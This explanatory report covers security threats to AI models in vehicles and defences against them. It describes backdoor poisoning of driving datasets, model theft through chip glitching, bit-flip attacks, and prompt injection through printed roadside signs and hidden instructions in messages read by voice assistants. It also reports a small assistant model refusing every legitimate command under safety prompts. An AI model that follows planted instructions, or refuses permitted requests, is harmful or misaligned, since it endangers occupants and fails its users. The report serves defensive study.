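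In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models. They exploited pickle, a file format that can run code when a file is loaded. Models exploiting the same weakness were still appearing there in early 2025.

Both cases involved conventional malware in places where AI developers download files, and the attackers did not need to change any model's answers. But malware on a developer's computer could also let attackers reach the training data and poison it.

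*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats to machine learning. More than half (55) came from research papers rather than records of incidents, with another 26 from MITRE ATLAS and 12 from the AI Incident Database.

No case of a poisoned model in a production car or train appears to be publicly known. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a manufacturer could easily mistake a backdoor's effect for an ordinary perception error.

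### How many images to check

If poisoned images make up a share p of a large dataset, a random sample of n images contains at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Poisoned share | Chance that 1,000 images include one | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

At half a minute per image, the last sample would take about 250 hours.

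The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every poisoned image. If they recognise only a share r of them, p becomes r · p. In the middle row, an auditor who recognises half of the poisoned images has a 39 per cent chance of success instead of 63 per cent. If nobody can see the poison, as with the images that change when software shrinks them, a larger sample doesn't help.

For the published driving attacks, recognising a poisoned image is a bigger problem than getting one into the sample. The smallest share of poisoned images above was 0.55 per cent, so a sample of 1,000 images would almost certainly include at least one. These experiments don't show whether 20 poisoned images would also be enough for an attack on a dataset of many millions.

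Good records make an audit much more efficient. Suppose all the poisoned images in the bottom row come from one contractor, who labelled 1 per cent of the dataset. Then 1 per cent of that contractor's images are poisoned, compared with 0.01 per cent of the whole dataset, so a sample of 1,000 of them will almost certainly include a poisoned one. To sample this way, the auditor needs to know each image's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has handled it since.

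### Checks on data and labels

To sign a dataset, the developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of every file and signs the list. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, so the developer can detect edits to stored files. Keeping every version also lets the developer go back to a clean one and retrain. But a signature does not protect against data that was poisoned before signing, including by a labelling worker.

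Duplicate labelling can catch a worker who deliberately mislabels images. If a second company labels a random 5 per cent of the images, the chance that this sample includes at least one of 20 mislabelled images is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Labelling 10 per cent raises the chance to 88 per cent. The second company must not see the first one's labels. A disagreement should lead to a check of the worker's other images, since one wrong label could be an honest mistake. Duplicate labelling misses poisoned images whose labels look correct, because both companies will agree on them.

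Outlier searches look for images or labels that differ from similar examples, such as a sign labelled 80 among hundreds of nearly identical signs labelled 30. They are less useful against natural-looking triggers, and they flag rare but valuable images, such as signs in snow. Han and colleagues suggest a more specific check for their attack, which is to compare each image before and after shrinking.

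### Searching the model for a trigger

Other searches examine the trained model. For each class, Neural Cleanse computes a pattern that would make the model assign other images to that class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. This could work for a speed-limit reader, which has a class for each limit. Han and colleagues ruled out Neural Cleanse and a similar method, STRIP, for lane detectors because they don't have classes.

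When researchers removed a few little-used parts of the network and retrained the rest, the backdoor remained intact. Removing more damaged the model's normal performance. Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Zhang and colleagues found that after 50 more passes through a clean dataset, the success of the mud attack had fallen by only 7.41 per cent. A manufacturer that adapts a supplier's model therefore can't assume that training on its own data will remove a backdoor.

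### Learning across a fleet

In federated learning, the cars keep their footage and do part of the training themselves. The server sends its weights w to K cars. Each car adjusts them on its own images and returns the change Δₖ, and the server averages the changes:

w_new = w + (1/K) · Σ Δₖ.

This protects drivers' privacy, but it also prevents the manufacturer from inspecting the images. Someone who controls one car can train on poisoned data or send an invented change. Oygenblik and colleagues consider this a possible route for a backdoor, although they know of no documented case.

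Suppose 99 cars each send the server an increase of 0.02 for a model weight, and a compromised car sends an increase of 10. The average is about 0.12, six times what it should be. Robust aggregation limits the compromised car's influence. If the server uses the median, the weight rises by 0.02. If it caps every change at 0.05 before averaging, the weight rises by 0.0203.

These methods work well against a few extreme values. They are weaker against an attacker who controls many cars, or who makes changes small enough to look normal and repeats them in every round. They can also discard legitimate changes. If only three cars in the fleet have driven in deep snow, their changes will look unusual, and taking the median may remove their effect. Some privacy schemes hide each car's change from the server, which makes these checks harder to apply.

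### Files, duties and suppliers

Safe file formats store only the weights and a description of the network, so loading a file doesn't run code. These formats would have stopped the malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, but they don't stop backdoors, which are in the weights and survive in any format. Smith and Ingram recommend loading files safely, verifying checksums or signatures, and testing in an isolated environment. They also warn that current software may still open older file types unsafely. In Keras, another machine-learning library, an attacker can exploit this by supplying a model file in an old version of the format.

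Separation of duties means that no one person can both alter the training data and approve the model for release. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds security to machine-learning operations, the practice of automating how an organisation trains, tests and releases its models. It defines eight roles, including one for security testing and incident response, and applies the framework to a pedestrian detector. Separating duties makes it harder for an insider to act alone. It doesn't stop two insiders who cooperate, or an outsider who places a doctored sign in front of a car that collects training footage.

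A bill of materials for a model lists its components, including datasets, pretrained weights, software libraries and training code, with the version and fingerprint of each. Wallace Ruiz recommends one alongside supplier verification. If a public dataset later turns out to be compromised, the manufacturer can use the list to quickly find the affected models and the cars that use them. The list can't show whether a component is poisoned, and it will lack anything a supplier left out.

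The contract should therefore require suppliers to name their data sources and subcontractors, keep training records, allow audits and report incidents promptly. It should also require notice before a supplier changes a dataset or hands labelling to another company. These terms don't detect poisoned data, and a supplier may not know that a model it adapted already had a backdoor. The manufacturer still needs its own test images, including dirty lenses and objects in odd places, and should keep them from the supplier so that nobody can train a model to pass the tests.

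## Protecting the model on board and its updates

Each car leaves the factory with a copy of the model, and the manufacturer no longer controls who has physical access to it. When a model runs in a data centre, outsiders can usually only send inputs and read the answers, and the operator can log their queries, slow them down or close their accounts. But a car's owner, a thief or the buyer of a used driving computer can work on the hardware directly for months, and the manufacturer might never notice.

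In a keynote listed in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity observes that confirmed security incidents remain largely limited to vehicle theft and chip tuning, in which owners alter their car's control software, often for more power. Researchers carried out the known thefts of secrets from driving computers, so these cases show that such theft is possible but not how often criminals do it.

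A competitor with a stolen model could skip years of collecting footage, labelling it and training a model on it. An attacker could use the stolen model's weights to compute patterns that deceive it directly, and test them without driving a car past a sign.

### Copying a model and extracting personal data

An attacker who steals the weights has the model itself. Even if the file that stores the weights is well protected, they may still leak while the model runs. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two Nvidia Jetson devices, small computers for running AI outside data centres, by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. Taking and aligning the measurements took about two days on one device and up to 12 days on the other. The analysis then took five to six minutes per weight.

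Recovering a million weights at five minutes each would take nine and a half years on one machine, or three and a half days on a thousand. The researchers consider moderate-sized models within reach of well-funded attackers, though they assume the attacker already knows the network's architecture. Nvidia advised preventing physical access, which a car maker can't do once it has sold the car.

Imitation doesn't require the weights. The attacker submits inputs xᵢ, records the answers and trains a second model g, with weights v of its own, to give the same ones:

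minimise over v: (1/n) · Σ D(g(xᵢ; v), f(xᵢ; w)),

where D measures the difference between two answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes methods that choose each query to reveal as much as possible, and one that succeeded with random data. Architecture theft, as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains, aims to reconstruct the network's design instead of its answers. The target need not be a vision model. Qifan Zhang and colleagues applied extraction in 2022 to localisation, the function that works out where an autonomous vehicle is, as *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) records.

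Wallace Ruiz recommends rate limiting, access control and detection to counter model theft. Rate limiting suits an online service better than a car, which has to process every camera image. At 30 frames a second, an attacker who can directly read the model's output collects 108,000 answers in an hour. Someone who can only watch the dashboard gets far fewer, so the manufacturer should keep the model's raw scores off the display and the diagnostic connector.

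Personal data can leak from the model or from ordinary storage. In model inversion, an attacker adjusts an input to maximise the model's confidence, which can reconstruct part of the training data. Smith and Ingram cite a 2015 experiment that recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. Driver-monitoring models could carry the same risk.

Reading the data a vehicle has recorded is much simpler. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* reports that researchers who broke into a Tesla's infotainment computer found recent GPS locations, contacts, call logs and calendar entries. Hiding a model's confidence scores does not protect this data. The manufacturer has to encrypt it, delete it after a short time and let the owner erase it before selling the car.

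### What researchers obtained from Tesla's computers

Three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin broke into Tesla's Autopilot computer by briefly disturbing a chip's power supply. Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data* reports that their tools cost about €600. According to the talk summary in CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the students gained full control of the system and could extract its code, user data and the unique key the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers.

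The team later examined the next generation, Hardware 4. The slides for *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, list the key that identifies the board and the key that encrypts the model's weights among the things an attacker can extract. The chip's root key seemed safe. The attack was mostly the same as before, and the team found no new countermeasures. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, which at 33 attempts a second is about one success every six seconds.

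With the encryption key, an attacker could decrypt the weights file outside the chip's protected memory, though the slides don't report a copied model or a deceptive pattern computed from one. Under the feasibility ratings discussed earlier, Tesla would have difficulty justifying a very low rating for weight theft from this hardware.

According to the CCC summary, the protection also keeps camera recordings and sensor data from third parties who could use them to investigate crashes. A manufacturer can partly solve this problem by giving investigators a controlled way to read crash records without access to the model's weights.

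### Start-up and encrypted weights

Verified boot protects the computer while it starts up. A small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the driving software. Keysight (2024) describes such a chain in Tesla's Hardware 3, where a security subsystem verifies all the software that loads after it. The Berlin attack disrupted a check in this chain. Repeating important checks and detecting disturbances in the power supply make such an attack harder.

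The weights need encryption as well as a signature, because a signature doesn't hide their values. In Hardware 4, the car downloads encrypted weights and decrypts them only inside the secure memory of the AI accelerator, the processor that runs the model. The design is sound, but the decrypted key was in another processor's memory, where the researchers could reach it. They recommend hardware key slots, which let the chip use a key that software can't read.

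An attacker can steal the model's weights by breaking into a single car, even if each car has its own encryption key, because every car decrypts the same weights. Separate keys do stop someone with one car's credentials from impersonating another car. A stolen decryption key doesn't let anyone sign a false model for the fleet, as long as the signing key never leaves the manufacturer.

### Isolated execution

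Trusted execution environments protect the model while it runs. The hardware sets aside memory that the ordinary operating system can't read, so an intruder who controls that system can only query the model.

In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) ran whole models in a newer form of isolation developed by the chip designer Arm. Before sending the model, the provider checks a hardware-backed report on the software in the isolated area. Isolation increased the number of processor instructions by at most 22 per cent. It made membership inference modestly less successful, by 8.3 per cent on average.

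Memory is a tighter constraint. OP-TEE, an implementation of Arm's older TrustZone technology, provides 32 MB, which is too little for three of these four models.

| Model | Size of the model | Memory for the isolated system |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet (images) | 16 MB | 400 MB |
| ResNet18 (images) | 44 MB | 450 MB |
| Inception v3 (images) | 95 MB | 1,750 MB |
| TinyLlama (text) | 1,169 MB | 2,000 MB |

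The last column includes an operating system and software libraries.

No compatible chip existed yet, so the team used a simulator that doesn't measure time reliably. They counted instructions on the main processor, whereas a driving model usually runs on an accelerator. If 22 per cent more instructions meant 22 per cent more time, a 50-millisecond computation would take 61 milliseconds, and a car at 100 km/h would travel another 30 centimetres.

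Running only part of a model in isolation saves secure memory. However, *Amulet* (2025) describes how this causes heavy data traffic and repeated encryption, and Abdollahi and colleagues cite evidence that even some of the weights can reveal information about the training data.

Their design also does not cover physical attacks or measurements of emissions, the methods that worked against the Tesla and Jetson computers. *DisARMed*, an attack on TrustZone in USENIX's *WOOT '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), exploits the trust that such isolation places in external memory chips. The ordinary system can still withhold processor time from the isolated model, so a braking function needs a separate guarantee that its model will run.

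### Bit errors in memory

A signature check at start-up doesn't detect changes made to the weights later. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in an adjacent row, an effect known as Rowhammer. Radiation and low voltage can also flip bits by accident.

The damage depends on which bit flips. Computers often store a weight in 16 bits, five of which hold the exponent, which sets the number's order of magnitude. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used Rowhammer on a workstation graphics card and cut the accuracy of five image models by 56 to 80 per cent by flipping a single bit in each. They had turned off error correction, and the attacker could run programs on the same card. In a car, an attacker would first have to break into the driving computer to run such programs.

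In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how such errors affect a whole driving function. They flipped two bits in Openpilot's model and ran the software in a simulator. When they chose the bits and timing carefully, 24.5 per cent of 400 runs ended in a forward collision and 61 per cent in a side collision. Flipping two random bits caused no collisions, so an ordinary reliability test with random errors would have missed the danger.

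The researchers chose double flips because standard error-correcting memory can't correct them. It can correct one wrong bit in each memory word, a short block of data, and detect two, so it corrects both flips if they are in different words. If they share a word, the computer gets a warning and can reload the weights, as long as its software responds. Lin and colleagues note that error correction can slow graphics cards and reduce their usable memory.

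The computer can also recalculate a fingerprint of the weights while the vehicle is moving. It has to do this often: in the simulations, errors that steered the car to the right led to a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average, so a check once a minute would come too late. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes two further measures: randomising where the software places data in memory, and rearranging a network to hide its most critical weights. It also cites an attack that used Rowhammer to read part of a model's weights, so protecting memory also helps prevent theft.

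### Between the model and the brakes

Suppose the camera model correctly detects a pedestrian and the planning software sends a command to brake hard. That command often travels to the brake computer over a controller area network (CAN), a shared line on which every connected computer can read all the messages. Classic CAN doesn't verify who sent a message, so an intruder on the network could send a false braking value. Testing the model would not reveal this problem, because its output was correct.

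A message authentication code prevents simple forgeries. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message and a counter, and the receiver checks it. The counter stops an attacker from replaying an old message. *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on classic CAN the recommended code takes 24 of the 64 bits in a message, leaving 40 for data. A random guess would succeed once in almost 17 million attempts, and the receiver could raise an alarm long before that.

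CAN XL, a faster version of CAN for future cars, allows much longer messages. But Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports that researchers found seven previously unknown flaws in the standard and confirmed them on commercial hardware. Someone who controls one computer on the network could intercept and replace messages, send different information to different systems or take a computer offline. Several attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar attacks on classic CAN.

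The flaws don't give an attacker a way into the car. The team used a test network rather than a vehicle. CAN XL is not yet widely deployed, so there is still time to correct the standard. The researchers propose rule changes, message authentication and systems that detect unusual activity. One manufacturer has already released a fix.

Authentication has a gap when several computers share a key. If the entertainment and planning computers share one, an attacker who takes over the entertainment computer can sign a braking request that passes the check. Serag and colleagues analysed CANsec, then a draft security layer for CAN XL, and its Ethernet counterpart MACsec. Both protected messages against outsiders but not against a compromised computer on the network. The two results are not fully independent, because several of the same researchers worked on the CAN XL study.

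Separate keys for each pair of computers reduce this risk, but a sender may then have to send the same message several times. Even separate keys don't help if the planning computer itself sends false values. The brake computer then has to check the braking request against other evidence, such as wheel speed and radar, which is hard to do reliably in a vehicle.

An attacker can also block messages without forging any. Only 5 of the 107 defence papers that Serag and colleagues reviewed focus on keeping the network available. The brake computer should therefore treat a missing message as a fault. If it waits 100 milliseconds for the message, a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time.

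### Releasing a new model

Manufacturers use updates to correct weak models, but an attacker can also use an update to replace a good model. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists trojaned updates and compromised retraining among the attacks on vehicle models. Besides satisfying the legal rules for updates, the manufacturer needs a technical procedure that covers more than the weights file.

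As the last step in the factory, the manufacturer should sign a single package containing the weights, the thresholds, the image-processing settings, the version number and a list of compatible hardware. It should keep the signing key in protected hardware and require two people to approve each release. The car checks the signature before it unpacks anything.

The car then checks compatibility. Suppose the old sign reader gave correct readings a score of about 0.9, and the car accepted anything above 0.8. If the new model is just as accurate but typically gives correct readings a score of 0.75, the car would ignore most signs under the old threshold. Installing the whole package or none of it avoids this mismatch.

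Before releasing a new model, engineers run it on the same ordinary images as the old one and repeat the attack tests on the exact version that will run in the car. They need enough runs to notice a change. For example, if the old model fails in 5 per cent of attacked approaches and the new one in 10 per cent, they need about 430 simulated approaches with each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

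A staged release limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. Suppose a fault affects one car in 10,000 each day. Running the update on 1,000 cars for a week gives only a 50 per cent chance of revealing the fault, while running it on 10,000 cars gives a 99.9 per cent chance. A staged release works for ordinary errors, but an attacker who has found a weakness can wait until the whole fleet has the update.

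The car must also reject old versions of the model. An old version may be vulnerable to a published attack, such as a sticker that fools it, but its signature is still valid, so an attacker could try to reinstall it. To prevent this, the car stores the lowest permitted version number in a hardware counter that can only increase.

That counter can hinder recovery. If the new version fails at start-up, the car needs the previous one, so it should keep both in separate storage areas and raise the counter only after the new version has passed its checks. Keeping both doubles the storage needed for the model. If a fault appears weeks later, the manufacturer can sign the earlier weights again under a higher version number, provided they have no known security flaw. If neither version starts, the car should switch off the function and tell the driver.

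### How a small retraining can undo a defence

Take the simple model from the explanation of evasion attacks, which adds up weighted pixels, and suppose it reads "30" when the total is positive. The attacker can lower that total by at most ε · Σ|wᵢ|. With m for the total on an unaltered sign, the reading is safe if

m − ε · Σ|wᵢ| > 0.

| | Total m on the clean sign | Σ\|wᵢ\| | Lowest total under attack, with ε = 0.01 |
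|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 2.00 | 190 | +0.10 |
| After retraining | 2.05 | 209 | −0.04 |

The retraining made the weights 10 per cent larger. The new model would score slightly higher than the old one in an accuracy test on clean signs, but the attack that failed before now succeeds.

Deep networks have no such simple formula, and these numbers are illustrative, not measured on a driving model. But the same thing can happen in deep networks. If engineers add 5,000 images of a new type of sign and retrain only on clean images, the training loss doesn't reward resistance to attack, so the weights can move in any direction that improves the score on clean images. Mixing in some attacked images may not be enough either, since the street-scene models that Halmosi and colleagues tested failed almost completely when half of their training images were clean.

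Engineers should repeat the adversarial training and the attack tests whenever they retrain the model. They also have to recalculate any patch certificates. Retraining doesn't affect the map rule for speed limits, because the rule doesn't depend on the model's weights, but engineers still have to check that the update hasn't changed the software that enforces the rule.

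## Guarding against false text, speech and data from outside the vehicle

A car running the exact model its manufacturer signed can still act on a false sentence on a roadside board, a hidden instruction in a text message or an invented report from another car. The car needs much of the information it receives from outside, so engineers can't block all of it and have to decide how much each source may influence what the car does.

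### How a written sign becomes an instruction

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text or actions. One part of it, the vision encoder V, turns the camera image I into lists of numbers. Another part, T, does the same with the developer's written prompt p, such as a question about what the car should do next. A language model F then processes both:

answer = F(V(I), T(p)).

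If someone holds up a board with "turn left" on it, the encoder represents those words too, and they reach F alongside the developer's prompt. The formula doesn't record who wrote which words. The model has learned from its training data to follow written requests and to take road signs into account, so it may follow the instruction on the board. A conventional sign classifier can't make this mistake because it has no class for an arbitrary sentence, although a computed pattern can still cause it to misclassify what it sees.

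Telling the model to ignore all writing would be dangerous. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) give the example of a "turn right" sign. It may guide the car around a roadblock, direct drivers to a car park, or come from someone who wants the car to drive off a cliff. They tested six existing defences, and all of them made models ignore too many useful signs.

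### The CHAI experiments

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, describes a systematic search for signs that change a model's decision. The attacker can query the model and knows the developer's prompt, but not the model's weights. A second language model first builds a list of promising short phrases, using the result of each attempt to improve the next. A search algorithm then tries these phrases in different colours to find the combination that works on the most images.

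The attack on driving targeted DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model questions about six camera images and then has it choose an action. The team ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, a much smaller open model. An attack succeeded if the model chose the attacker's action. On the images used to design the signs, attacks succeeded in 81.8 per cent of cases with GPT-4o and about 55 per cent with InternVL. The table shows the results on new images and in a test with a small robotic car.

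| Test | Model | Attacker's action without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

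InternVL looks more resistant to the attack, but it also drove worse. On a third of the new DriveLM images, it chose the attacker's action even when no sign was present, so adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, a more capable model could be easier to attack in this way.

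The wording mattered more than the colours. When the attacker wanted GPT-4o to proceed, phrases from the list in plain colours worked in 66 per cent of cases, and optimising the colours as well raised this to 84 per cent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby may not understand the instruction on a sign.

In the robot test, a second robot blocked the way and the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o recognised the obstacle and mentioned a possible collision, but still chose to proceed because of the printed sign. The percentages measure wrong commands given in response to photographs from the robot's camera, not crashes.

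These results do not show that cars on sale are vulnerable. Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models not adapted to driving. The DriveLM tests used recorded images, so the car could not correct itself in later frames, and they included no lidar, map or separate safety check that could overrule the model. The only test in which the vehicle's decisions affected what it saw next was a simulated drone landing, where a sign diverted the drone to an unsafe roof in 92 per cent of runs.

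GPT-4o is also an old model, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that, in tests outside driving, instructions hidden in images succeeded 47 per cent of the time against GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and 85 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results for one model don't carry over reliably to another. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that attacks typed as text worked about five times as well as attacks written in an image against GPT-4o, twice as well against Claude, and about equally well against Qwen3-VL and Mistral.

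*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) used adversarial patches in a simulator to hide pedestrians at a crossing and to change a car's steering on a highway. *ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupted only the text that a reasoning model receives, not the images. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) inserted a sentence into the prompt telling the model to ignore everything else and give a nonsense reply, and the model stopped producing driving decisions. The last two attacks require access to the prompt, for example through a compromised cloud service or infotainment system. Ordinary access control can prevent that, but it can't prevent attacks that use physical signs.

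### Which cars use these models

By late 2026, vision-language models were in use on public roads, but companies had disclosed little about how written words affect them.

Waymo has published the most detail. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025), its main model includes a vision-language component, trained using Gemini, for rare situations. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, this component can prompt the car to take another route even if the lane beside the fire is clear. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce its behaviour, and a separate onboard validation layer checks the paths they propose. Waymo (2026) confirmed in August that it uses vision-language models for slower reasoning, while a faster part combines the sensor data for immediate control. A slide in Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, lists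 text prompts among the inputs and text tokens among the internal outputs. Words in the scene could therefore plausibly influence the car's reasoning, but any dangerous path that resulted would still have to pass the validation layer.

The Chinese car maker XPENG launched its vision-language-action system, VLA 2.0, in March 2026 (XPENG, *AI Transforms the World*, 2026). Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) dates the full rollout to 22 September. In November, the company introduced a way to run the system on another type of chip (Sia, *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*, 2026). We cannot tell from the name "vision-language-action" whether a sentence on a roadside board can change the car's path.

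It is less clear which model runs in Mercedes-Benz's new CLA. Chea (2026), in *First Nvidia AI-powered Mercedes self-driving car to hit roads in Q1*, reports Nvidia's announcement that the car would feature Alpamayo, its family of reasoning models for driving. But SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) describes Alpamayo as more like a teacher model that car makers adapt. Lautier (2026), in *Nvidia et Mercedes s'associent pour la conduite autonome avec la nouvelle CLA*, reports that the driver must supervise the car and that a conventional safety system runs alongside the AI.

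Alpamayo is also part of the companies' plans for later cars, as Zurvas (2026) describes in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*. In October, none of the European robotaxi, van and truck projects based on Nvidia's hardware was running as a full commercial service, according to Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*.

No published study appears to have tested written commands on any of these production systems.

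### Voice assistants

Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Intent to Action* that Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have added ChatGPT-based features to their voice assistants, and that BMW has announced similar plans. Such an assistant can understand a freely worded request and choose a function to carry it out, such as navigation, heating or the door locks. Whether it should do so depends on the situation, since unlocking the doors is usually harmless in a parked car but dangerous at motorway speed.

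Afroze and colleagues gave five models 202 situations, each with a command, the speaker's role, the state of the vehicle and the available functions. The models chose one of seven responses, including carrying out the command, refusing it, asking for confirmation and leaving the action to the driver's manual controls. In 161 situations, carrying out the command immediately was wrong. GPT-4o and two Gemini models made this error two or three times each (1.2 to 1.9 per cent), and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B made it 22 times (13.7 per cent). Two errors in 161 are compatible with a true error rate of about 4 per cent.

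Better instructions helped only partly. With general safety advice, the even smaller Llama 3.2 3B never wrongly carried out a command, but it also refused all 41 legitimate ones. With detailed rules, it refused 17 of the 41 legitimate commands and carried out 6 that it should have refused. The researchers conclude that a separate component must check permissions and the vehicle's state before any function runs.

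These tests used spoken requests, so they don't measure resistance to hidden instructions. Suppose a driver asks the assistant to read out new messages, and one contains a sentence telling the assistant to send the car's location to a stranger. The model receives the driver's request and the message as one text, and may follow the instructions in both. A web page or calendar entry could contain the same sentence. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes such attacks on assistants already in use as practical and dangerous.

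Limiting what the assistant is permitted to do reduces the harm when its model is deceived. An ordinary program outside the model can let the assistant change the music or temperature immediately but require the driver to accept a new destination. It can let the assistant unlock the car only after the driver confirms and the wheel sensors show that the car is stationary. The driver should have to use the car's own controls to switch off lane assistance, and the assistant should have no connection to the steering or brakes.

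Private data needs a further rule, because reading a message and sending data are each harmless alone but can leak private information when combined. While the assistant is processing a message or web page, it shouldn't be able to send contacts or locations without approval. The permission program must write the confirmation request and show the real recipient and content on the screen, because a deceived model might show the driver only "Continue?" If requests were too frequent, drivers would learn to approve them without reading, so the program should reserve them for actions that could cause real harm.

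### Detections from other vehicles

In cooperative perception, vehicles share what their sensors detect. If a lorry hides a pedestrian from one car, a car on the other side can report the pedestrian's position. Vehicles can exchange raw sensor data, finished detections or feature maps, which are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes from the sensor data. Feature maps use less bandwidth than raw data and keep more detail than finished detections.

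A valid digital signature shows that the holder of the key sent exactly this message, but not that the message is true. Someone who controls a properly registered car can sign a false report of a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, and the signature will be valid.

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) fabricated shared data and succeeded in more than 86 per cent of simulated attacks. They also developed a check in which vehicles jointly look for contradictions, such as a car reported in a place that another vehicle sees as empty. The check detected 91.5 per cent of the attacks, with false alarms in 3 per cent of cases.

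Three years later, two members of that team helped to design an attack that avoids such contradictions. The attack, described in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), shifts the reported position of a real car by no more than half a metre in each frame. The true and false positions overlap so much that the data conflict over little space. Checks that compare whole feature maps do no better, because the attack changes about 50 of some 140,000 locations.

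The small shift becomes dangerous when the receiving car predicts movement. Suppose the false position of a car in the next lane drifts sideways by half a metre over 0.2 seconds. That implies a sideways speed of 2.5 metres a second, so a simple prediction would put the car 5 metres to the side two seconds later, well into the receiving car's lane. Real prediction software smooths its data, but in the study the predicted path still moved by up to 10 metres on average. In a driving simulation, the attack caused needless braking in 9 of 12 cases. When it instead hid a car's real approach, it raised the risk of collision in 4 of 10 cases.

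Existing checks detected fewer than 13 per cent of these attacks. The researchers' check examines only objects that could affect the car's path. If the shared data and the car's own sensors disagree about such an object, the software compares the vehicles' feature maps only at that spot, where the false data stands out more. This method detected between 58 and 84 per cent of the attacks, with false alarms in 5 per cent of cases.

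That false-alarm rate limits how the car can respond. If one in every 1,000 checked objects is false and the check detects 80 per cent of the false ones, only about one alarm in 63 will be genuine. Braking hard at every alarm would do more harm than the attacks, so the car should instead ignore the shared data about the object that triggered the alarm and rely on its own sensors.

### Maps, cloud services and remote assistance

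Other outside sources can fail in similar ways, by accident or because someone interferes with them.

| Source | False | Late | Absent | What the car must do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Wrong speed limit, or a lane that doesn't exist | Old layout at roadworks | No independent check on the camera | Follow the visible road more slowly, or stop |
| Cloud services | A false hazard slows or diverts many cars | The warning arrives after the hazard | No live traffic data, and fewer voice functions | See, plan and brake with the models on board |
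| Remote assistance | An assistant describes a blocked path as clear | The advice fits a scene that has changed | A car that can't resolve a situation has to wait | Reject unsafe advice, and stop out of the way of traffic if possible |

A digitally signed map can still contain a wrong speed limit, so the car should compare the map with lane markings, road signs and other traffic, and drive more cautiously if they don't match. Reports from several cars can correct an outdated map, but the server shouldn't accept a new speed limit based only on reports from one car, or from several accounts that one person may control.

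In remote assistance, a person outside the car looks at its camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. If the reply arrives two seconds after the image, a car moving at 50 km/h will have travelled 28 metres. Each reply should therefore carry the time and position it applies to, so that the car can reject it once it has expired or the scene has changed. The car also has to check the suggested path with its own sensors, because an attacker could have stolen that person's login details.

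A remote assistance service that works well for one car may be overwhelmed when many need it. Suppose a power cut disables traffic lights, 500 cars ask for help at once, and 20 assistants need 30 seconds per request. The last car waits 12.5 minutes for its answer. An attacker who jams the mobile network can make the wait indefinite. A driverless car therefore needs a way to clear a junction, or at least stop safely, without a reply.

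### How well the defences work

The most direct defence against written commands is to separate instructions from observed text. The developer can label the prompt as an instruction and everything the camera records as evidence, but the model may still follow commands in the recorded text. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that OpenAI has admitted such attacks can probably never be ruled out completely.

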